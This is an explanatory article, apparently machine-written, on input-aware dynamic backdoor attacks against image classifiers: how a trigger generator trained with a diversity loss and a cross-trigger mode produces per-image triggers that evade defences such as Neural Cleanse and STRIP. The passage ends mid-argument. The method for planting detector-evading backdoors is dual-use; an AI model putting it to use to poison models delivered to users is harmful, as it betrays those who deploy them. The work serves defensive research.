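# Input-specific backdoor triggers made by a generator trained with a diversity loss

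## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and what does a fixed trigger give away?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. When an input carries a particular change, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. On other inputs it works as its owner expects. Early attacks on image recognition used the same mark as the trigger on every picture, and most early defences relied on that sameness. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) instead trained a second network to compute a different trigger for every image.

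### How a backdoor gets in

An image classifier assigns labels to pictures. Its input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, and its output is a probability for each possible class. It picks the class with the highest probability. The network computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training uses a collection of images with known labels. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The user then tests the network on other labelled images held back from training.

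Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is true. If a small mark in the corner of an image predicts the label, the network will learn to detect that mark. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited this in *BadNets*, one of the first studies of the threat. They worked with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels they chose. They had checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so no unaltered digit could set off the backdoor. Then they retrained a standard network on the originals and the altered copies together. They added no components to the network, so the same weights that recognise the digits also have to detect the mark.

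A network can easily learn a backdoor alongside its normal task. In one version of the attack, the network is trained to classify a marked digit as the next digit up. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, and failed to give the attacker's label on only 0.56% of marked images. A customer who tests such a network only on clean images would see no sign of the backdoor.

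Gu and colleagues then backdoored a detector for US traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by a network without the backdoor. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

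### The injection formula

Later papers write the stamping of a trigger as a single formula. A trigger *t* has two parts. The mask *m* fixes which pixels change and how strongly, and the pattern *p* fixes what they change to. Applied to an image *x*, the trigger produces

B(x, t) = x(1 − m) + p·m

with the arithmetic done separately at each pixel. Take a dark pixel with brightness 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a pattern value of 1.0 at the same spot. If the mask is 0 there, the result is 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 0 = 0.2, and the pixel stays as it was. If the mask is 1, the result is 0.2 × 0 + 1.0 × 1 = 1.0, and the pattern has replaced the pixel entirely. A mask value of 0.25 gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 1.0 × 0.25 = 0.40, a slight brightening that a viewer might overlook.

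The BadNets patch uses a crude mask, with a value of 1 inside a small region and 0 everywhere else. In *Neural Cleanse*, a study of how to find and remove backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues pointed out that values between 0 and 1 let an optimiser adjust the mask in small steps, just as training adjusts weights. They measured a trigger's size by adding up its mask values, so a solid 4 × 4 square has size 16.

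### Measuring an attack

An attacker needs two things at once, and there is a number for each. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label, the answer the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define both as probabilities over the test set. With *f* for the classifier, *y* for the correct label and *c* for the target label:

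clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

attack success rate = Pr[f(B(x, t)) = c]

Even a classifier without a backdoor can score above zero on the second number. If the test set includes images from the target class and its ten classes are equally common, the classifier will score about 10% by labeling those images correctly.

The target label can follow either of two rules. In a single-target attack every triggered input goes to the same label, whatever it shows. In an all-to-all attack an input of class *y* goes to class *y* + 1, and the last class wraps round to the first. The all-to-all rule asks more of the network, which must still work out the true class of a triggered image before it can give the wrong answer that the attacker wants. (Gu and colleagues used "single target" in a narrower sense, for one chosen digit turned into one other digit. Nguyen and Tran use the wider sense.)

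Most of this literature also uses two image collections besides MNIST. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes, which Nguyen and Tran shrink to 32 × 32 pixels.

### Who controls the training

How dangerous a backdoor is, and who might catch it, depends on what the attacker can control. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because the attacker has to plant the association and later present the trigger. The attacker can plant the association in two quite different situations.

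In one setting, the attacker can only alter training data, and the victim trains the network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume an attacker who may know the network's design and the training algorithm but never runs it. According to Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, the poisoned data could come from a dishonest data curator, a crowdworker paid to label images, or any compromised data source. Tran and colleagues needed only 250 mislabelled images, against a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000, to send about 90% of triggered test images to the target label, while accuracy on clean images stayed at its usual 92–93%. This setting gives the defender one advantage, because the poisoned images are in the training set and a careful search may find them.

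In the other situation, the attacker trains the whole model and hands it over. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. BadNets covers this case. The malicious trainer may add data, change any training setting or even write weights by hand, as long as the returned network has the agreed design and passes the customer's accuracy test. NIST classifies attacks on the model itself as "model poisoning" and links them to the supply chain that delivers models to users.

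The input-aware attack by Nguyen and Tran assumes an attacker with this full control over training, which the method needs because the network that computes triggers and the classifier that responds to them learn together. The customer receives the finished classifier but never sees its training data, so they cannot use defences that inspect the training set, and Nguyen and Tran leave these out of their tests. The customer has only the model, some clean images of their own, and the inputs that arrive once the model is in service. The assumption is strong, though realistic for anybody who downloads models from strangers. Success under it does not show that an attacker who can only add images to a dataset could do the same.

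### What a universal trigger gives away

A universal trigger is one fixed trigger that works on every input. An attacker can print it once as a sticker and put it on any stop sign, with no computation at the time of the attack. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, call this universality the main strength of such attacks, but they also base their defence on it, because a mark that works everywhere behaves in ways that no ordinary feature of an image does. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, sort the existing defences into three families, each of which relies on a different consequence of using the same trigger for every input.

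One consequence is that a defender can search for the trigger without ever having seen it. Suppose the target label is "cat". The trigger is then a small change that turns every picture, whether of a frog or a truck, into a "cat" as far as the model is concerned. For a label without a backdoor no such small change should exist, and a defender would have to repaint a good part of each picture to get the same effect. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as a shortcut between regions of the input space and put the point as an inequality. Let δ(all → c) be the smallest single change that sends all inputs to label *c*. Then

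δ(all → c) ≤ |t|

where |t| is the size of the trigger, because the trigger itself is one such change. And |t| is small, since a large trigger would attract attention. So the defender takes each label in turn, lets an optimiser look for the smallest mask and pattern that push all available clean images to that label, and becomes suspicious if one label is far cheaper to reach than the rest. This procedure is trigger inversion. What it recovers can be close to the original: for a white 4 × 4 square on MNIST, Wang and colleagues got back a mark of size 12 in the same corner.

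A universal trigger also keeps working when the rest of the image changes. Gao and colleagues used 600 poisoned images to train an MNIST network to classify any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. When they blended other digits over a clean 8, the network's predictions varied, as expected, but when they did the same to an 8 with the square, it predicted 7 every time. A defender can also do the reverse, cutting a suspicious region out of one image and pasting it onto a set of clean ones to see whether their predictions all switch to the same label. Nguyen and Tran note that many defences, however they find a candidate trigger, end with a check like this.

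A fixed trigger also leaves a trace in the model's activations, the outputs of its internal units. Chen and colleagues reason that a triggered image and a genuine image of the target class receive the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. If the target class is stop signs, for example, a genuine image has the features of a stop sign, while a triggered image has the features of something else plus the trigger. With a fixed patch, the activations do differ. Wang and colleagues picked out the units most involved in the backdoor and found them at least three times as active on triggered images as on clean ones. Tran and colleagues explain that training tends to produce such a trace because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, so amplifying it from layer to layer helps the network predict the label. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the poisoned images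 did not separate from the clean ones in raw pixels, but did in the later layers.

This last opening depends less on universality than the other two do. Chen and colleagues' reasoning would hold for a trigger used only once, because the network would still reach "cat" from a triggered image of a frog by an unusual route. When the trigger is shared, the network takes the same unusual route for every triggered image, so those images form a group that fairly simple statistics can pick out.

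Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that every use of a fixed trigger exposes it. A defender with a single triggered input can copy the trigger onto a set of clean images, then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on those images with their correct labels until the trigger stops working. This requires no detection method, but the defender must realise that the input contains a trigger and tell the trigger apart from the picture, which is easy with a yellow square on a stop sign and much harder with a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

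Nguyen and Tran call the universal trigger an "Achilles heel" and propose to make the trigger depend on the input. In place of one fixed *t*, a function *g* computes a trigger *g(x)* from each image *x*. Variety alone would not be enough, because a thousand different marks that each work on every picture would still pass the cut-and-paste test. They therefore also demand non-reusability: a trigger made for one image must fail on any other. If *x′* is a different image from *x*, the classifier has to satisfy

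f(B(x, g(x))) = c and f(B(x, g(x′))) = y

so that an image with its own trigger gets the target label *c*, and the same image with a borrowed trigger keeps its correct label *y*. A classifier that met both conditions perfectly would offer no single small change for trigger inversion to find. A trigger cut from one image would do nothing on the next, a captured input would give away only its own trigger, and the triggered images would have no common mark to draw them together inside the model.

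## How are the trigger generator and the classifier trained together?

Nguyen and Tran train the classifier together with a trigger generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a trigger for it. They want the classifier to respond to an image's own trigger but not to one generated for a different image. Each training step updates the weights of both networks to lower the same loss. After training, the attacker gives the customer the classifier and keeps the generator.

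### The definition of a strict input-aware attack

Nguyen and Tran call an attack input-aware if every trigger is a function of the clean image it is applied to, *t = g(x)*. This definition is weak because the function may be constant, so a generator that put the same yellow square on every image would qualify. They therefore define a strict input-aware attack, which must also meet two conditions for every pair of different images *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*.

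One condition is diversity. There must be some number ε > 0 such that

‖g(xⱼ) − g(xᵢ)‖ / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ > ε

The double bars stand for the overall size of a difference. If ε is 0.1 and two photographs lie 10 units apart, their triggers must lie more than 1 unit apart. A function is Lipschitz continuous when the distance between any two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. The condition here sets a minimum distance instead, so Nguyen and Tran describe *g* as reverse Lipschitz continuous.

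The other condition is non-reusability: a borrowed trigger must not change an image's label.

On a finite set of images, the diversity condition holds as long as no two images get exactly the same trigger, because the ratio then has a smallest value above zero and ε can be any positive number below it. Even triggers that differ in one barely visible pixel would meet the condition. In practice, the size of the ratio matters, and a penalty called the diversity loss pushes it up during training.

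Non-reusability, on the other hand, cannot hold for all possible images. Both networks are continuous, so a tiny change in the input makes only a tiny change in the output. If *x′* is a copy of an image *x* with one pixel slightly brighter, the generator gives the two almost the same trigger, and *x* with the trigger of *x′* looks almost the same as *x* with its own. If the classifier confidently labels one of these pictures "airplane", it will also label the other "airplane". The condition can hold only among images that differ enough from each other, as different photographs in a dataset usually do.

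### Two generators, one for the mask and one for the pattern

Nguyen and Tran use separate encoder-decoder networks to generate the trigger's mask and its pattern. In each, the encoder shrinks the image to a coarse summary, and the decoder expands the summary back to full size.

For the colour images of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the encoder has three stages. Each stage slides 3 × 3 filters over its input and then halves the width and height. An image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, becomes a 4 × 4 grid with 128 numbers at each position. Three decoder stages restore the original size, and a last layer outputs colour values between 0 and 1. Because everything passes through the coarse grid, the trigger's value at one pixel can depend on what the image shows elsewhere. For the smaller MNIST digits, the encoder and decoder have two stages each.

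The pattern generator returns three colour values for each pixel. The mask generator returns only one value per pixel, so the mask applies the trigger equally strongly to that pixel's red, green and blue channels.

### Why the mask must stay small

Nguyen and Tran require the average mask value to be far below 1 so that the trigger stays inconspicuous. The mask also has to leave enough of the original image visible for the classifier to judge whether the trigger belongs to it. Under the injection formula, a mask of 1 everywhere would replace the whole image with the pattern, so a frog carrying a truck's trigger would be identical to the truck carrying its own trigger. The classifier could not then label the first image "frog" and give the second the target label, as the attacker wants.

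The limit comes from a penalty during the mask generator's training. TrojanVision's *dynamic*, a documentation page for the image-recognition part of the backdoor toolkit TrojanZoo, lists the settings of a reimplementation. A norm loss with a weight of 100 penalises mask values above 0.032, and a diversity loss with a weight of 1 penalises masks that resemble each other. At a mask value of 0.032, a pure white pattern raises a dark pixel's brightness only from 0.2 to about 0.23, which a viewer would hardly notice. But the generator can still exceed the threshold at some pixels if doing so lowers the diversity loss enough. A NeurIPS reviewer of Nguyen and Tran's paper looked at the sample images and called the added triggers "very visible".

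The norm loss and the diversity loss depend only on the images and their masks, so the mask generator can be trained before the classifier. Nguyen and Tran train it for 25 epochs (passes through the training set) and then freeze its weights, which they found made the joint training more stable. Each image's mask is then fixed, and only the pattern can still change. The injection formula multiplies the pattern by the mask, so wherever the mask is 0, the pattern has no effect on the image and the classifier's errors produce no gradient for the pattern there.

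### Three modes in the classification loss

Earlier attacks trained the classifier on clean images with correct labels and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Nguyen and Tran add a cross-trigger mode, in which an image carries the trigger of another, randomly chosen image and keeps its own correct label. Suppose the target label is "airplane", as in their CIFAR-10 examples, *x* shows a frog and *x′* shows a truck:

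| Mode | Picture given to the classifier | Wanted label | Probability | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | the frog | frog | 1 − ρb − ρc = 0.8 | L(f(x), y) |
| Attack | the frog with its own trigger | airplane | ρb = 0.1 | L(f(B(x, g(x))), c) |
| Cross-trigger | the frog with the truck's trigger | frog | ρc = 0.1 | L(f(B(x, g(x′))), y) |

The classification loss is the sum of these terms over the training images, with one mode drawn at random for each image. (The published formula uses ρa for the attack probability, while the surrounding text uses ρb.) In an all-to-all attack, the target label in attack mode changes from *c* to *y* + 1, and the other two modes stay the same.

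*L* is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the wanted label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

### One batch of 100 images

For a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, for example, the training program pairs each image *x* with another image *x′* from the training set and computes triggers for both. It calculates the diversity loss from these pairs, so all 100 images contribute to the loss, including those that the classifier will receive without a trigger.

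Next the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each image. If the number is below 0.1, the image gets its own trigger and the label "airplane". If it is between 0.1 and 0.2, the image gets its partner's trigger and keeps its correct label. Otherwise the image stays clean. A batch has on average 10 attack images, 10 cross-trigger images and 80 clean ones, though the first two counts often differ from 10 by about three.

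The classifier then labels all 100 images. The program adds the classification loss to the diversity loss, which has a coefficient of 1, calculates how each weight in the classifier and the pattern generator affects the total, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The classification loss on the clean images trains only the classifier, because those images carry no trigger. The loss on the 20 triggered images trains both networks. From the cross-trigger images, for example, the classifier learns to ignore a trigger made for another image, and the generator learns to make triggers that are easier to recognise as belonging to another image.

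A rough calculation shows why this favours a classifier that compares the trigger with the image. Assume that a confident right answer costs nothing, that a confident wrong answer leaves 1% for the wanted label and so costs 4.6, and that none of the triggered images really shows an airplane. Here is what four possible strategies would cost on the batch:

| What the classifier does | 80 clean | 10 attack | 10 cross-trigger | Total |
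|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every trigger | 0 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Answers "airplane" whenever it detects a trigger | 0 | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| Detects a trigger and splits its answer evenly between "airplane" and the true class | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| Checks whether the trigger belongs to the image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second strategy is an ordinary backdoor with a universal trigger. Without the cross-trigger mode, the loss would not penalize this strategy, so training would not push the classifier beyond it. With the cross-trigger mode, a classifier that can only detect whether a trigger is present minimizes its loss by splitting its probability between the target label and the true label. It can lower the loss further only by distinguishing an image's own trigger from one generated for another image.

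The balance between the two probabilities affects how much the classifier gains from learning the comparison. If only one image in 100 carried a borrowed trigger and ten carried their own, a classifier that could not tell them apart would do best to give "airplane" a probability of about 91%. Its total loss would be only 3.4, so learning the comparison could reduce the loss much less. Nguyen and Tran set both probabilities to 0.1 in their experiments, and another reviewer of their paper asked how sensitive the attack is to that choice.

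### Why both networks have to change

In principle, an attacker could leave the classifier alone and train only a generator against it, because ordinary classifiers already make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. A reviewer of Nguyen and Tran objected that adversarial examples already differ from image to image and can be made without tampering with the training. TrojanVision has a setting that freezes the classifier and trains the generators to exploit its existing weaknesses.

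An adversarial attacker has to find changes that fool a classifier somebody else trained, whereas a backdoor attacker can train the generator on the classifier's own training data while also adjusting the classifier to fit the generator's output. Ma and colleagues argue that this joint training makes the classifier give the target label a far higher score than any other label when the right trigger is present. The backdoored classifier also learns to reject triggers made for other inputs, which a frozen classifier cannot learn to do.

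Input-specific triggers worked poorly when the attacker had far less control over the classifier. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) studies an attacker who steps in only when a finished model is quantized, meaning that its weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory, and who plants the backdoor through the choice of rounding. Input-specific triggers reached an attack success rate of only 14.48% when borrowed triggers had to stay harmless, even though the experimenters relaxed their own rules and gave the attacker extra labelled data to train a generator. They attribute the low rate to the small amount of data available during quantization and the lack of a well-trained generator. The attacker also had limited control over the weights, so the result does not isolate the effect of joint training, but it suggests that the method depends heavily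 on the full control over training that Nguyen and Tran assume.

### Matching a trigger to its image

The classifier cannot determine from the trigger alone whether to give the target label, because each trigger is valid only on the image it was generated for.

The classifier receives the clean image and the trigger blended into one picture, and it has to determine both what the image shows and whether the trigger is the one the generator would have made for that image. Nguyen and Tran make a similar point when they examine their models with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a prediction. They explain that the network cannot rely on one small region because it has to match the trigger with the image.

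How fine this matching has to be depends on the pairs used in training. Cross-trigger mode picks the partner at random, and in CIFAR-10 nine partners out of ten belong to a different class. Suppose the triggers encoded only the class of the image they were made for, with one kind of mark for frogs and another for trucks. A classifier that compared the mark with the visible class would reject nearly all borrowed triggers, although a trigger from one frog would work on every other frog. With ten equally common classes, its cross-trigger accuracy, the share of images with a borrowed trigger that it still classifies correctly, could reach about 91%. The extra point comes from real airplanes, for which the target label is correct. Nguyen and Tran report 88.16% for CIFAR-10, which is compatible with such coarse matching. Their 95.25% on MNIST is too high for it, so the classifier must be using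 more than the class on that dataset.

Harder counterexamples can force a network to learn a finer distinction. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), a later attack, used one fixed and barely visible warp of the image as the trigger. When Nguyen and Tran trained only on clean and warped images, the attack worked, but the network had learned to detect stray pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. Trigger inversion then found a small pattern of scattered dots that set off the backdoor. They fixed this with a "noise" mode, in which an image goes through a disturbed version of the warp and keeps its correct label. They made the disturbed warps by adding noise to the real one, because this made training more effective than using completely random warps. These counterexamples were therefore close to the real trigger, whereas a random partner in the input-aware attack will only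 occasionally provide one that close.

### Images that neither network has seen

An attacker usually wants to use the backdoor on a new picture. This is simple with a universal trigger, because the same mark appeared thousands of times in training. In the input-aware attack, the picture and its trigger are both new. A reviewer of Nguyen and Tran's paper therefore expected input-specific triggers to be more fragile than a universal one when test images differ from training images, and asked whether the reported results came from unseen data. The published paper reports test-set results, in which nearly all triggered images receive the target label. Nguyen and Tran stress that the classifier recognises these triggers after learning only from training images.

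The training procedure makes it hard for the classifier to succeed by memorising particular pictures. Joint training runs for about 600 epochs, and each training image appears about 60 times with its own trigger. The pattern generator changes between those appearances, so a trigger memorised from one would often be different at the next. The changes are largest in the early epochs, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, starts at 0.01 and falls tenfold every 100 epochs. Each image also appears about 60 times with a trigger borrowed from another image, usually a different one each time. On CIFAR-10 that makes some 3 million borrowed-trigger pictures, but 50,000 images can form about 2.5 billion such pairs, so the classifier is trained on just over 0.1% of them at most. To reject borrowed triggers in the other pairs, it needs a rule that works beyond the examples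 used in training.

A single generator makes every trigger, and similar images lead to related triggers. A test image from the same collection resembles many training images, so its trigger will tend to resemble ones the classifier has already learned to match. But photographs from another camera or in unusual light could lead the generator to produce triggers unlike any in training, and good results on the standard test sets do not rule this out. *Lilith* (2026), a study of backdoors whose triggers change between training and use, notes that input-aware attacks already expose the classifier to diverse triggers during training. The same study says it is still poorly understood how well a backdoor carries over to a much broader range of triggers than it was trained on.

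## What does the diversity loss do, and what happens without it?

The diversity loss makes the generator produce different triggers for different images. Cross-trigger mode depends on this difference because it trains the classifier to distinguish an image's own trigger from one generated for another image. Nguyen and Tran call the loss a prerequisite for training the generator, because without it the generator would produce the same trigger for every image.

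### A penalty that grows as triggers converge

For two images *x* and *x′*, the diversity loss is

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The top line is the distance between the images and the bottom line is the distance between their triggers. Training lowers the sum of this term and the classification loss:

L_total = L_cla + λ_div · L_div

Nguyen and Tran set the weight λ_div to 1. Training cannot change the images, so it can reduce L_div only by increasing the distance between the triggers.

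The diversity loss is *D/d*, where *D* is the distance between two images and *d* is the distance between their triggers. Suppose two photographs are 10 units apart. If their triggers are 5 units apart, the loss is 10/5 = 2. If the triggers are only 0.1 apart, the loss is 10/0.1 = 100. The slope of the loss with respect to *d*, which is −*D/d*², determines how strongly training pushes the triggers apart. At *d* = 5 the slope is −0.4, so a small increase in *d* lowers the loss by about 0.4 times that increase. At *d* = 0.1 the slope is −1000, so the push is 2,500 times as strong.

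The classification loss may pull the other way, since a classifier finds similar triggers easier to learn. Assume for simplicity that it pulls two triggers together with a constant strength *k*. They come to rest where the two forces are equal, at

d = √(λ_div · D / k)

With a diversity loss weight of 1 and images 10 units apart, a pull of 0.4 leaves the triggers 5 units apart, a pull of 10 leaves them 1 unit apart, and a pull of 1000 leaves them 0.1 units apart. No finite pull can merge them. The real pull changes throughout training, so these numbers only illustrate the shape of the penalty. The distance between triggers grows with the square root of the weight, so an attacker has to quadruple the weight to double the distance.

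The image distance in the numerator lets similar images keep similar triggers:

| Image distance | Trigger distance | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | −1000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | −20 |

Two nearly identical pictures of a frog, 0.2 apart, can have triggers only 0.1 apart and still give the same loss as a frog and a truck whose triggers are 5 apart. If the numerator were a constant instead of the distance between the pictures, the most similar pairs would dominate the loss. The generator would then have to give two almost equal pictures sharply different triggers, so a little camera noise could change the whole trigger.

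The diversity loss compares the generator's patterns before the mask scales them down. Where the mask is 0.03, two patterns that differ by 1.0 in brightness produce finished pictures that differ by only 0.03. Some of the diversity that the loss measures may therefore barely appear in the classifier's input. In TrojanVision, the masks have their own diversity loss, so they have to vary too.

### An average in training, a bound in the definition

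L_div is the reciprocal of the ratio in Nguyen and Tran's diversity condition. A pair of images meets the condition that this ratio is above ε exactly when its loss is below 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, every pair would need a loss below 10. A generator is therefore reverse Lipschitz if its loss stays below some fixed bound for all pairs.

However, training lowers only the average loss across pairs, so some pairs of triggers can still be nearly identical. If 99 pairs have a loss of 2 and one pair has a loss of 100, the average is 2.98, which looks harmless even though the triggers in that one pair are almost the same. The average does limit how common such pairs can be. When it is 3, at most 3% of the pairs can have a loss of 100 or more, because a larger share would alone push the average above 3.

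That limit applies only to the pairs sampled during training. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, one partner per image and about 600 epochs, training samples about 30 million of the 1.25 billion possible pairs. Random sampling also rarely pairs two very similar photographs, so the loss has little direct influence on how the generator treats them.

The generator cannot satisfy the strict definition for colour images in any case. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which the pattern generator's encoder compresses to 2,048. Any continuous function that does this for all possible pictures must give some different pictures the same code, and those pictures then receive the same pattern. This need not stop an attacker, since the attack only needs distinct triggers for the photographs people actually submit. The strict definition is best read as an ideal that the loss approximates on typical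 pairs of pictures.

### Why a generator settles on one pattern

Suppose training uses only clean images and correctly triggered images, and early on the classifier happens to associate some mark slightly with "airplane". Adding that mark lowers the loss on every attack image in the batch, whether it shows a frog or a truck. The generator uses the same weights for all images, so an update that strengthens the mark on the frog tends to strengthen it on the truck too. The classifier is then trained on the mark more often and learns it faster, so adding the mark lowers the loss even more. No term in the loss rewards variety. A constant output is also about the simplest function a network can compute, because its last layer can produce one regardless of the image.

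Researchers who build image generators call this problem mode collapse, which means that a network that should produce many kinds of output produces only one or a few. It is common in conditional generative adversarial networks (conditional GANs). In a conditional GAN, a generator makes a picture from a given input, such as a sketch, and a list of random numbers, while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish these pictures from real ones. The random numbers should make the pictures vary, but the generator often learns to ignore them.

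Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain how collapse can feed on itself. Suppose one training update moves the output for one input a distance *e* closer to a popular result. They show that the same update also drags along the outputs for neighbouring inputs, within a radius of up to

r = e / (4s)

where *s* is, roughly, the smallest ratio of output distance to input distance around that input. With *e* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5, the radius is 0.1. If the generator has become so flat that *s* is 0.005, the radius is 10, and one update can sweep a great many inputs towards the same result. The argument depends on the ratio and not on what the inputs are, so it should apply equally to a generator whose inputs are photographs and whose outputs are triggers. Keeping the ratio high, as the diversity loss does, shrinks the neighbourhood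 that each update can drag along.

The tendency also appears in generators of adversarial noise, which attack classifiers without a backdoor. *NAG* (2017) warns that a loss that rewards only fooling the classifier can leave the generator with a limited set of effective perturbations. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) describes the extreme case, a "degenerate" generator that makes a single strong perturbation. Both add a diversity term to prevent this.

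The later paper *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) trains a GAN to make backdoor triggers and gives it each image's class label as an extra input. Without the label, the generator was more likely to collapse to uniform features, but the attack success rate fell only slightly, so an attacker who watched only that rate could easily miss a collapse.

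### The same ratio in image generation

Two groups working on conditional GANs used nearly the same formula a year before the input-aware attack. In *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2019) generate pictures from two random codes and maximise the distance between the pictures divided by the distance between the codes. Yang and colleagues maximise the average of the same ratio but cap each pair's ratio at τ, so raising it further does not improve the objective. They drop the cap when the generator's outputs are already bounded.

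Nguyen and Tran minimise *D/d*, the distance between two inputs divided by the distance between their outputs, instead of maximising *d/D*. The slope of *d/D* with respect to *d* is always 1/*D*, so for inputs 10 units apart it is 0.1 whether the outputs are 5 units apart or 0.1. A steady pull towards identical outputs would merge them completely if it were stronger than this slope times the loss weight. With *D/d*, the push grows as the outputs get closer, until it matches the pull.

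The averages differ too. Imagine a generator with only two possible outputs, so that about half of all random pairs get the same one. If the ratio is 0 for those pairs and 2 for the rest, the average is 1, the same as for a generator that gives every pair a ratio of 1. A cap at τ = 1 would expose the difference, with averages of 0.5 and 1. The reciprocal exposes it more drastically, because a single pair with identical outputs has an infinite loss. (A program needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

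Mao and colleagues measured the effect of the weight on a network that turns the layout of a building's façade into a photograph. They scored diversity by the average difference between pictures generated from one layout, and quality by the distance between the generated pictures and real ones, where lower is better:

| Weight of the diversity term | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
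| Diversity | 0.0003 | 0.0155 | 0.0929 | 0.1888 | 0.1393 |
| Distance from real pictures | 134.95 | 126.31 | 88.41 | 92.45 | 338.45 |

With no diversity term, the network produced nearly the same picture every time for a given layout. A weight of 1 fixed this and also improved picture quality. At a weight of 3, training became unstable, the pictures got much worse, and even diversity fell. Yang and colleagues saw a similar limit on a similar task. A weight of 8 raised diversity from 0.01 to 0.18 and reduced the distance from real pictures from 85 to 57, but a weight of 20 raised diversity by only another 0.02 and increased the distance to 191.

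These experiments support the claim that a term of this form prevents collapse, and they suggest that its weight must be chosen carefully, but they don't show which weight an attacker should choose. Mao and colleagues also settled on 1, but the two weights aren't comparable because one formula is the inverse of the other and the main losses differ. A conditional GAN is meant to produce several outputs for one input, so its diversity term compares those outputs. The trigger generator has no random input and always gives the same image the same trigger, so its diversity loss compares triggers across images. Its classification loss keeps the triggers effective, much as a GAN's discriminator keeps the pictures realistic.

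### Training with parts removed

Nguyen and Tran tested on CIFAR-10 what each component contributes. They trained the attack without cross-trigger mode, without the diversity loss, and without either:

| | With diversity loss | Without diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| **With cross-trigger mode** | Clean accuracy 94.65%, attack success rate 99.32%, cross-trigger accuracy 88.16%; passes Neural Cleanse | All three figures stuck at about 10% |
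| **Without cross-trigger mode** | Clean accuracy and attack success rate unchanged, cross-trigger accuracy about 10%; Neural Cleanse index 9.43 | An ordinary backdoor with a universal trigger, as in BadNets |

Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion detector of Wang and colleagues, flags a model when its index exceeds 2. The model trained without cross-trigger mode scored far above that threshold.

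The cross-trigger accuracy of about 10% in that run means that triggers made for one image worked on other images almost every time. Only the real airplanes, one test image in ten, still counted as correctly classified. The triggers were interchangeable even though the generator was trained with the diversity loss throughout.

Cross-trigger mode supplies the training examples that teach the classifier to reject a trigger generated for a different input. The diversity loss makes the triggers differ enough for the classifier to learn this.

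In principle, the classification loss alone could do both. In the batch of 100 images worked through earlier, a classifier that can only detect a trigger cannot get its loss below about 13.9, while one that matches triggers to images can reach 0, so the loss rewards making triggers specific to their images. But when all triggers look alike, the classifier can't learn to match them to images. And as long as it ignores the differences between triggers, its errors don't show the generator which differences would help. Neither network can easily improve without a change in the other. The diversity loss solves this by separating the triggers regardless of what the classifier is doing. Once the triggers differ, the classifier can learn non-reusability, and cross-trigger mode trains it to do so.

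### Triggers that look different and work everywhere

A generator can satisfy the diversity loss and still make reusable triggers. For example, it could copy each image at half brightness and paint a white 4 × 4 square in the corner. Outside the square, two patterns differ by half as much as their images do, so the diversity loss is low, about 2 for nearly every pair. Yet every pattern contains the same white square, and a classifier could react to the square alone. The diversity loss on the mask doesn't rule this out either, since faint variation elsewhere in the mask would satisfy it.

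Interchangeable triggers may even help a defender. If every generated trigger works on every image, Wang and colleagues' bound on the smallest change that sends all images to the target label applies to each trigger:

δ(all → c) ≤ the smallest |g(x)| among all images x

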